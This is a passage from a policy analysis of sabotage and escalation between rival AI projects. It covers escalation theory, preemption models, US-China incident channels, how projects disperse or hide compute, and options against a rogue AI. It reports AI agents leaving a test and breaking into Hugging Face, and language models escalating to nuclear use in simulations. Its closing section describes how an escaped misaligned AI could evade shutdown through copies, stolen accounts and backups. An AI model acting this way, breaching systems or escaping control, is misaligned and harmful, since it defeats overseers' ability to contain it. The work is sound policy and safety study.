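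During a war between two AI powers, a state could make a plausible case for striking a data center that was training a model for its enemy's forces, since the law considers an object's intended future use. The United States defines military targets more broadly than most countries do and includes some industries that sustain a war effort. A strike on a commercial project whose military value was still a prediction would be much harder to justify, because the law requires a definite military advantage. In peacetime, the attacker would first have to justify using force at all.

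## Whether attacks could stay limited

A state that attacked a rival's AI project in peacetime would want to delay the rival without starting a war. But the rival would choose how to respond, and might use more force than the attacker expected. Strategists studied this problem during the Cold War, when any clash between the superpowers could have turned nuclear.

### Kahn's rungs and Schelling's limits

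Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) describes a ladder of 44 rungs. They run from an "ostensible crisis", in which governments hint at trouble without being fully serious, to "spasm or insensate war", in which both sides fire everything they have. Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups, and more than half lie beyond the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Kahn wanted to show that even a nuclear war could stop before it reached the top. He offered the ladder as a metaphor and did not expect states to climb it one rung at a time.

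The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that two sides who cannot negotiate may still settle on a limit if it stands out to both of them. "No gas" is a limit everyone understands, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. During the Korean War, American bombers stayed out of Manchuria and communist aircraft left American bases in Japan alone, although nobody had signed an agreement to do so.

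Schelling's limits hold because they mark a difference in kind, which both sides can see without measuring anything. "No physical attacks on data centers" would be such a limit, but "no attack that sets training back more than three weeks" would not, because only the victim would know how much time it had lost.

### What both sides would have to see alike

An escalation ladder restrains two states only if they rank hostile acts in roughly the same order, can tell which act has taken place, and can stop without escalating further. Each of these conditions is harder to meet for AI projects than it looks.

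The published AI escalation ladders rank acts by method, with cyberattacks below missiles, but a victim may care more about the damage. A cyberattack that wrecked a city's power transformers could seem worse than a missile that hit an unoccupied computing hall. The same attack can also hurt one country more than another. Export controls make destroyed chips harder to replace in China, so Beijing would have reason to treat a strike as more serious than Washington intended.

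Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why the victim of a network break-in often cannot tell whether the intruder means to spy or to sabotage. Access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage. Sometimes the choice of target gives a clue. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt the networks, partly because the networks contained little worth stealing. An AI laboratory has much worth stealing, so the choice of target would not show which purpose the hackers had.

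A physical attack would be easier to recognize, but its purpose might be no clearer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a large Pentagon cloud contract since 2022. If missiles hit several of their data centers, American commanders might think China was trying to cripple US forces before a wider war. *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by the nuclear policy expert James Acton, warns of a similar danger that an attack on satellites supporting ordinary military operations could look like an attack on nuclear forces that use the same satellites. An attacker could try to hit only sites that did no military work, but it would need inside knowledge to identify them.

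To end an attack, the attacker must keep control of it, and the victim must believe it is over. A saboteur that has hidden code in many networks can promise to do nothing more, but cannot easily prove that it has removed all of the code. If AI agents carry out the attack, they may go beyond their assigned targets, as OpenAI's agents did when they left a test and broke into Hugging Face.

A state may also escalate faster because it is running out of time. Suppose China expects an American project to succeed in six months and decides to escalate gradually, waiting six weeks after each attack for an answer. Four attacks would take up about six months, so China could keep to that pace only if each attack delayed the project by about six weeks. If the first attack delayed it by only a week, Chinese leaders who thought they were about to lose everything might skip the intermediate attacks and move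 straight to much more severe ones.

### Small steps and vague threats

Schelling also described how an opponent can evade a threat. In his example, a child who has been forbidden to swim sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step clearly breaks the rule. Schelling called this "salami tactics" because each step, like a thin slice of salami, is too small to fight over.

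AI developers can produce the same effect without intending to. Suppose a government would risk war to remove a 20% chance that its rival would dominate it, and each new model raises that chance by two percentage points. The government would not fight over any one model, so when the tenth brings the chance to 20%, it looks much like the ninth, which the government tolerated. This is the red-line objection to deterrence by sabotage. Abecassis made a version of it when he wrote that none of the small steps in AI progress obviously justifies an attack.

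Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a vague threat can still deter. The best reason to think so is Schelling's idea of the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state can deter a rival without promising to attack over a particular step, as long as every step carries some risk of an attack. If each new model has a 5% chance of provoking an attack, a developer that releases ten models has about a 40% chance of provoking at least one, and a developer that releases twenty has about a 64% chance. A state can also respond to small steps with small acts of sabotage and increase the pressure gradually, so it never has to choose between war and doing nothing.

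Both replies have drawbacks. The threatening state shares the risk of war it creates. Its rival will also lower the 5% estimate each time a new model goes unpunished.

Vagueness is also better at deterring a rival from crossing a red line than at keeping the response limited. A rival that does not know what would provoke sabotage may proceed more carefully, but once the sabotage has begun, it also does not know what would end it. A state could reduce this problem by keeping the trigger vague but making the limits of its response clear, for example by promising never to use missiles first, though it would lose whatever extra deterrence the threat of missiles had provided.

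### How states have answered cyberattacks

Some historical evidence suggests that cyberattacks stay limited. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that the operations seldom led to serious escalation or won concessions.

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for an attack on a prized technology project. It destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran did not respond with armed force. American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks that overwhelmed American banks' websites and wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Cyberattacks can also take the place of force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

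A cyberattack could still draw an armed response. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, so the case does not show that a cyberattack would start a war between countries at peace.

In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other kinds of attack that did the same damage. Schneider had found similar caution in crisis games played by experienced officials and officers at the US Naval War College. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan gave a practical explanation in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019): governments cannot produce cyberattacks on demand or predict their effects well, and the damage is usually modest.

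This evidence suggests that a cyberattack on one training run would probably not provoke a missile strike. It is weaker evidence about how a state would respond to a campaign that could stop a frontier AI project. Governments have mostly launched cyberattacks that they expected to get away with, and no victim thought its future depended on the target. If victims have held back because the damage was small, they may not hold back after an attack severe enough to protect the attacker from a rival's AGI.

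### Games about an AI race

No superpower has yet attacked another's AI project, so some of the evidence has to come from simulations. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies as the technology advances. They concluded that races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their paper relies on what the facilitators observed, so it can show recurring patterns but cannot measure how likely an attack would be. The designers of any such game also decide how well sabotage works, which largely determines whether players find it worth trying.

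Other simulations test what might happen if AI systems advised on the response or chose it themselves. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of fictional countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose a nuclear attack. Those models are now far out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. Governments will still be tempted to automate their defenses because cyberattacks are so fast, and automation would leave officials less time to notice that a limited exchange is growing.

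### When striking first is worth it

Formal models can show which beliefs make an attack attractive. The nuclear formula used earlier to examine MAIM comes from David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A state that waits gets zero, because nuclear deterrence keeps the peace. If a first strike costs *I*, succeeds with probability *π* and otherwise brings a disaster that costs *D*, it is worthwhile only if the prize for success exceeds

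*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Suppose a strike does 1 unit of harm, and a failed strike leads to a disaster that does another 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the benefit of succeeding has to be about 12 units for the attacker to break even. At 50%, it has to be 102 units, which is more than the harm from the disaster.

Tan thinks AGI removes this restraint. In his AGI case, however, a state is deciding whether to deploy its own system, not whether to attack, and *π* is the chance that the system stays under control. If the state waits, its rival deploys instead, and both countries suffer the disaster if the rival's system escapes control. Waiting is therefore worth −(1 − *π*)*D* rather than zero. Deploying carries the same expected loss, so the loss cancels and the threshold falls to *I*/*π*. With the same numbers and a 50% chance of control, a prize worth 2 is enough.

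This produces what Tan calls a "suicide region", in which a state deploys even though it expects a net loss. If the prize is worth 50, deploying gains the state 25 on average from the prize but loses it 50 from the disaster and 1 from deploying itself, for a total of −26. Waiting for the rival to deploy is worse, at −50.

The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to go ahead. Let *w* be the chance that it does so if the first state waits, and assume that nothing happens if it does not. The threshold then becomes

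*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

This is Tan's result for AGI when *w* = 1 and the nuclear formula when *w* = 0. The table again assumes a 50% chance of control.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed if the disaster costs 100 | Prize needed if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 102 |
| 50% | 52 | 502 |
| 0% | 102 | 1,002 |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the rival would also hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12, and a worse disaster raises it further. Tan's claim that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference therefore applies only to two countries that consider each other unstoppable. A verified agreement or a believable threat of sabotage could lower *w*.

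Two other considerations weaken restraint again. Tan's equations assign coming second a value of zero, although he describes it as a loss of sovereignty. Counting it as a loss lowers the threshold. A state may also think it would handle AGI more safely than its rival. If it puts its own chance of keeping control at 50% and the rival's at 40%, and considers the rival certain to go ahead, Tan's formula gives a threshold of −18, which means the state would deploy even if its only gain were keeping the rival from deploying first.

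*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. In its basic model, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline approach and a faster one that neglects safety. If the perceived risks of haste exceed the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the paper considers countries that can still decide whether to race, while his model begins with the race already under way. The formula with *w* covers both situations, since a country in the middle of a race has less reason to expect restraint.

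Root adds sabotage to his model. In its simplest version, the United States and China would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. The possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable, and so does playing the game repeatedly. The effect of repetition is surprising because it often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. But neither that punishment nor a reputation for restraint helps much if one round might decide the contest.

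The nuclear formula can also describe an attack on an AI project if waiting has a price. Call the expected loss from letting the rival finish *K*. The threshold for attacking is then

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D* − *K*) / *π*

where *π* is again the chance that the strike succeeds and *D* is the cost of the war that follows if it fails. With a 50% chance of success, the attacker needs a prize worth 102 if waiting costs nothing, but only 22 if waiting costs 40. If waiting costs more than 51, it will attack with no prize at all. This is the arithmetic behind skipping rungs, and it shows why the risk of retaliation may not restrain a government that expects to lose its independence anyway. Burdette and Demelash likewise make leaders' expectations central to the risk of war.

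A leading state could reduce *K* by giving its rival a share of the benefits. Tan proposes this to remove the incentive to deploy first, but in his model, with the numbers above, the second country would need to get about 49.5% of the prize before the first would wait as long as is best for the two countries combined. A government might promise this much before it had AGI, but if AGI made it dominant, nobody could force it to keep the promise.

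Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both projects are far from success, since neither country has to fear a surprise. Near the end, the same information could cause panic. A country that learned its rival was weeks from success might deploy an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing, or it might attack. Monitoring therefore has to come with a way for the two governments to talk about what they see.

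### Talking during a crisis

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after a missile crisis in which messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. In September 2026, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. In announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called these "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", while the Chinese government called them "AI incidents". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

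Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already led the first meeting of the accompanying AI dialogue that month. In November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round would be on November 27.

The channel will do little good until both sides agree on when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

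Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed a similar agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the November talks to define what counts as a major risk and decide which incidents each side must report, how soon, and what happens if a government does not report one. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

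Such a channel is better suited to accidents than to sabotage. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how one government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A denial alone would hardly help. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China attacked them on purpose. If an innocent China would always deny it and a guilty China would deny it 90% of the time, a denial would lower their estimate only to 47%. If China also shared technical records that a guilty government could fake convincingly only 20% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 15%.

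A policy of covert sabotage would make this worse. A state that secretly damages its rival's training runs has to lie about doing so, and once caught, it will struggle to convince the rival that a later accident was not sabotage. The channel would protect both countries best if they agreed to leave each other's projects alone, or at least to acknowledge every attack they made.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That could prevent the kind of automated escalation that Rivera and colleagues simulated, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump also spoke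 in favor of minimal safeguards for AI, but when reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

American and Chinese military officers also met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents is progressing slowly because American officials disagree about it. In early December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said publicly that the United States was not seeking China's "strangulation" or regime change. If Chinese leaders believed him, they would expect to lose less by coming second in AI, and so have less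 reason to attack an American project.

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) emphasizes regular contact rather than the line itself. Past crises support this view. China canceled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

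## How a determined project would adapt, and how long each measure would hold it

A limited attack would leave a project with researchers, money and probably some of its chips. Its owner would look for a way to continue, and a cautious owner would have prepared one in advance. The owner could spread training over more sites, hide some of them, store spare chips, find methods that need less compute, or take a finished model from somebody else.

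### Training in several places at once

A training run normally uses one tightly connected cluster, because the chips have to combine their results at every step. Developers can divide a run between distant sites by giving each site a full copy of the model and a share of the training text. Each site calculates how its share would change the weights. The sites then average these changes, and each applies the average to its copy before the next step.

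Splitting a training run across sites adds little time if dedicated cables connect them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber. Each exchange between sites would take less than a quarter of a second, after about five seconds of computing, so a run that took 100 days in one place would take at most 105. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

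Companies have begun to spread training across several buildings or sites because they are short of power, not because they expect an attack. Epoch AI notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that Meta has already trained models on the first stage of Prometheus, a cluster in Ohio that will connect several buildings and draw about a gigawatt. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to join sites in different regions. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large site where they can get the power, because a dispersed run is harder to manage.

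If a project spread its training run across 23 sites, an attacker would have to hit many more places to stop it, and every surviving site would have a copy of the model. But a thief could also steal the model from any of the 23 sites. The cables connecting the sites are another weak point, though a company can repair a cable much faster than a data center.

Sites with slower connections can use a method called DiLoCo. Each site trains alone for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments, and then shares only the total change to the model. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which sites also don't have to wait for each other. A coordinating program merges the updates from whichever groups of chips have sent them, and a group that failed catches up when it comes back online.

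Google's researchers tested this version by simulating a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Each chip failed about once a year, which meant more than two failures a minute across the cluster. With the chips in eight groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% under the usual method, even when that method could drop failed machines and continue. Both methods produced models that scored about the same on standard tests. In another experiment, the researchers temporarily added chips during a run, at most quadrupling the number, and cut the training time by 38%. They also mixed two generations of chips without making the model worse. A project that had lost its best data centers could therefore make good use of older or borrowed chips.

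The simulated failures were random, however, and the failed chips returned to service. An attacker would choose its targets, perhaps including the machines that run the coordinating program, and would try to keep them out of service. The largest models in these experiments had nine billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method was also used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of only two to five gigabits per second.

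### Training over the public internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link a few clusters from communities that pool their computers over the internet. A rival could still find the companies' clusters by satellite, but might not find the pooled computers.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report what they call the largest training run of the second kind. Their 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and could join or leave at any time. Nobody vetted the participants, so a checking program tested whether their updates improved the model and rejected the worst. The software compressed each update more than 146-fold before sending it. A slow network doesn't rule out bigger models, since *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes pre-training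 one with 107 billion parameters over a network that carried one gigabit per second.

Training over the internet is less efficient than training at one site for two reasons. First, chips sit idle briefly while they wait for data. BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026), an article from a blockchain company, reports that each round took about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Second, the model improves less per computation when sites train separately. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the loss kept growing at that rate, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one site.

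The Covenant run was still small. It used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter for each token. That is roughly half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and a thousandth of the compute used in the largest known runs. Its model performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama 2 model of the same size. Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch doubts this will happen, because volunteers are unlikely to collect enough chips this decade.

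A government could order its companies to connect their machines, so it would not need volunteers. A Covenant participant's server has eight B200s, which have roughly the computing power of 18 H100s, so it would only slightly exceed the draft treaty's exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100s.

A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states that value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their compute centralized even if they could disperse it. But a state determined to build superintelligence would have no reason to agree.

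### Hidden sites and spare chips

Epoch AI's estimate can also show how much computing power a project would lose by spreading out to hide. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s and puts 10,000 at each of ten sites, about the size at which satellite searches become unreliable. If each eightfold increase in the number of sites wastes a third of the remaining compute, the ten sites would do the work of about 64,000 chips in one place. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would do the work of about 41,000. The project would be slower but still large, and it would have more buildings, suppliers and employees that could reveal it.

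A stockpile of chips protects against both an embargo and an attack if the owner stores it away from its data centers. Chips in use rarely fail, so a modest reserve would cover ordinary breakdowns for years. After a strike, the owner would also need somewhere to run the reserve, so it would have to stockpile transformers and cooling equipment as well.

Spare chips are much less help in keeping up with the frontier. If the compute for a leading model grows fivefold a year, a project that doubled its working chips by drawing on storage would keep pace for only about five months. Before then, billions of dollars' worth of chips would have sat unused while better ones came out.

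### An illustration: losing six sites out of ten

The delay from an attack depends on what survives. Suppose a developer plans a three-month training run on ten equal sites. After one month, an attack destroys six of them, but the developer keeps its latest checkpoint. It has two months' work left and 40% of its capacity, so it needs five more months and finishes three months late.

In general, if *R* is the work left, in months at full capacity, and *s* is the share of capacity that survives, the delay is

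*R* × (1/*s* − 1)

| Capacity that survives | Time to finish two months' work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 months | 3 months |
| 20% | 10 months | 8 months |
| 10% | 20 months | 18 months |
| 7.7% | 26 months | 24 months |
| 5% | 40 months | 38 months |

To delay this run by two years, the attacker has to remove more than 92% of the developer's capacity, which means disabling all ten sites. If the run used 23 equal sites, the attacker would have to disable 22.

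An attack also has to keep the sites disabled. If the developer replaced the six lost sites after three months, the delay would fall from three months to 1.8 months. The delay to a run cannot exceed the length of the outage multiplied by the share of capacity lost, so no attack can cause a two-year delay if the developer recovers within a year.

The delay also depends on when the attack comes and whether the checkpoint survives. An attack a week before the end of the run would delay completion by only ten or eleven days. If the developer lost its checkpoint in the original attack, it would have to repeat the first month's work, and the delay would grow from three months to five and a half.

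Considering a single run also understates the harm to a project that wants to stay at the frontier, because its next model will need more compute. If that requirement grows fivefold a year, a developer that has lost 60% of its capacity will be about seven months behind its former schedule until it rebuilds, and one that has lost 90% will be about 17 months behind.

### Better algorithms shorten the delay

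The illustration assumes that the developer keeps using the same methods. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *a* each year, a project with a tenth of its capacity could repeat the original run in its original time after

*t* = ln 10 / ln *a*

years. That is about 2.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold.

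The developer could shorten the delay by improving its methods before restarting the run. If it had lost its checkpoint and restarted at once with a tenth of its capacity, it would need 30 months. At the threefold rate, it could instead spend 11 months improving its methods and then finish the run in another 11. At the sixfold rate, the whole process would take about 17 months, less than the 20 months it would need to continue from a surviving checkpoint with the old methods. To delay such a developer by two years, the attacker would have to remove about 93% of its capacity at the threefold rate and more than 97% at the sixfold rate.

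Nobody knows the exact rate. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, which means the project with a tenth of its capacity would have to wait 1.4 to 3.9 years. Their data ended in 2023, before developers began to rely on reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used benchmark scores and estimated higher rates.

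Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the past improvement in algorithms came from methods that save more compute in larger runs, so small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If that remains true, a developer with little compute would gain less than the average rate of progress suggests. It would also have fewer chips for experiments, though it could still use methods that others published.

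### Taking a model from somebody else

A developer that steals a finished model can skip the training run, and a few surviving sites could probably run the model. It may not need to steal one. If the best publicly downloadable models stay about four months behind the frontier, a developer whose own training is set back by a year can still use one of those models. The developer would lose any chance of leading for the moment, which may be all that its rival wanted. But if the rival wanted to keep the developer from having dangerous AI, the delay would last only until somebody else published a sufficiently capable model.

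A country that holds back its rival but continues its own work creates a model that the rival will try to steal. An attack on one project therefore achieves much more if the other leading developers also stop, or at least keep their models secret and secure. The draft treaty would require them to stop.

### How long each measure would last

The table gives rough judgments, not measurements, of how long each measure would delay a project whose owner was determined to continue.

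| Measure | A company without state support | A state that imports its chips | A great power with its own chips | Can the other side repeat it? | Does it need the target's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring with an agreed training limit | A halt while its government enforces the limit | A halt while the state complies | A halt while the state complies | Yes, as long as inspectors have access | Yes for a state; a company has to obey its government |
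| Chips with expiring permits | A halt until it finds other chips or breaks the protection | The same, though a state has better laboratories for breaking it | None, unless it puts permits in its own chips | Yes, at every renewal | Partly: buyers accept the permits, but a chipmaking state has to agree |
| Refusal of chips and cloud access | A halt if it rents and every provider refuses; otherwise slower growth | Little at first, then years as its chips fall behind | Probably months, and less each year | Yes, but substitutes improve | No |
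| Covert sabotage | Days to months | Days to months | Days to months | Yes, but it gets harder after each discovery | No |
| Overt cyberattack | Hours to weeks, or longer if equipment breaks | The same, with longer waits for imported parts | Hours to weeks, or longer if equipment breaks | Only with new ways in | No |
| Missile or drone strikes | Months to years, or a halt if investors give up | Years if nobody will replace its chips | Months, or more than a year if it loses most sites | Yes, with a growing risk of war | No |
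| Wider hostilities | Depends on the war | Until the war ends, or longer if it loses | Impossible to predict | Already continuous | No |

Monitoring causes no delay by itself, but an agreed limit depends on it.

A company's project is the easiest to stop because others can end it even if the founders are determined to continue. Investors may refuse to replace a destroyed data center, a cloud provider may close the account, and the company's own government may withdraw its permission.

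A state that imports its chips can overrule its investors but can't order a foreign factory to supply it. If it loses 60% of its capacity under an embargo, it may finish its current model within months and then be unable to train a better one. Its best protection would be an ally that makes chips.

A great power can rebuild with its own chips, so holding it back takes repeated attacks. If it reopened one site a month, an attacker would have to strike about 24 times to keep every site closed for two years. If each strike had a 2% chance of starting a major war, the chance of war over the two years would be about 38%. The attacks might also persuade the government to treat AI as a wartime priority and give the project more money, electricity and staff.

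### If the rival is itself a misaligned AI

A company or government can decide to stop because of its losses, but a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, may not be deterred by losing a data center if copies of it are running elsewhere. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, that such a system "might be impossible to deter or threaten."

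An uncontrolled AI would be easiest to stop while it was still confined to its developer's data centers. The developer could cut the power and, unlike the owner of a rival project, would have its own reasons to do so if it recognized the danger. But it might not recognize the danger in time. In RAND's exercise about rogue agents, players took about a week of game time to learn that uncontrolled AI was behind the cyberattack. By then, the AI was spreading through computers around the world.

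An escaped system still needs chips to run. Cloud providers could make it harder for the system to rent chips by checking their customers, and expiring permits could eventually disable chips it had taken over. These measures would probably limit the number of copies but not remove them all, because a capable system could use stolen accounts or ordinary computers.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) covers what the United States could do at that stage. It includes only measures the country might carry out alone, at short notice and across the world. It leaves out strikes on power plants and computing sites because they would be hard to do on a global scale.

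The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude. At full strength, the pulse could damage small electronic components. But a windowless metal building would reduce the field inside about tenfold, and large data centers may have similar protection. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the continental United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between detonations.

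An electromagnetic pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers, and losing the grid could still deprive the AI of electricity. But people would lose power and communications too, while the AI might recover from backups or use shielded robots. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

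Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably incomplete. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Disrupting the routing system that directs traffic between networks. The United States would need control of nearly all the major backbone operators, and most of them are probably abroad.
- Shutting down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
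- Disconnecting the physical exchanges and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private links and hundreds of smaller exchanges would remain.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and coordinate that work without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialized AI against the rogue system. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. This second version could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power wherever it could find it. But to win, it might need so much independence that people lost control of it too. Vermeer thinks these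 tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they remain highly speculative.

He suggests governments could combine the methods, for example by using specialized AI first and then restricting the internet to limit the rogue system's spread. Even this might fail, so he gives priority to preventing such a crisis and planning for one. Countries that had planned together could respond quickly in their own territory, for instance by cutting power to the affected data centers. For that to work, China and the United States would have to agree beforehand on what evidence would make each shut down its own data centers at the other's request.
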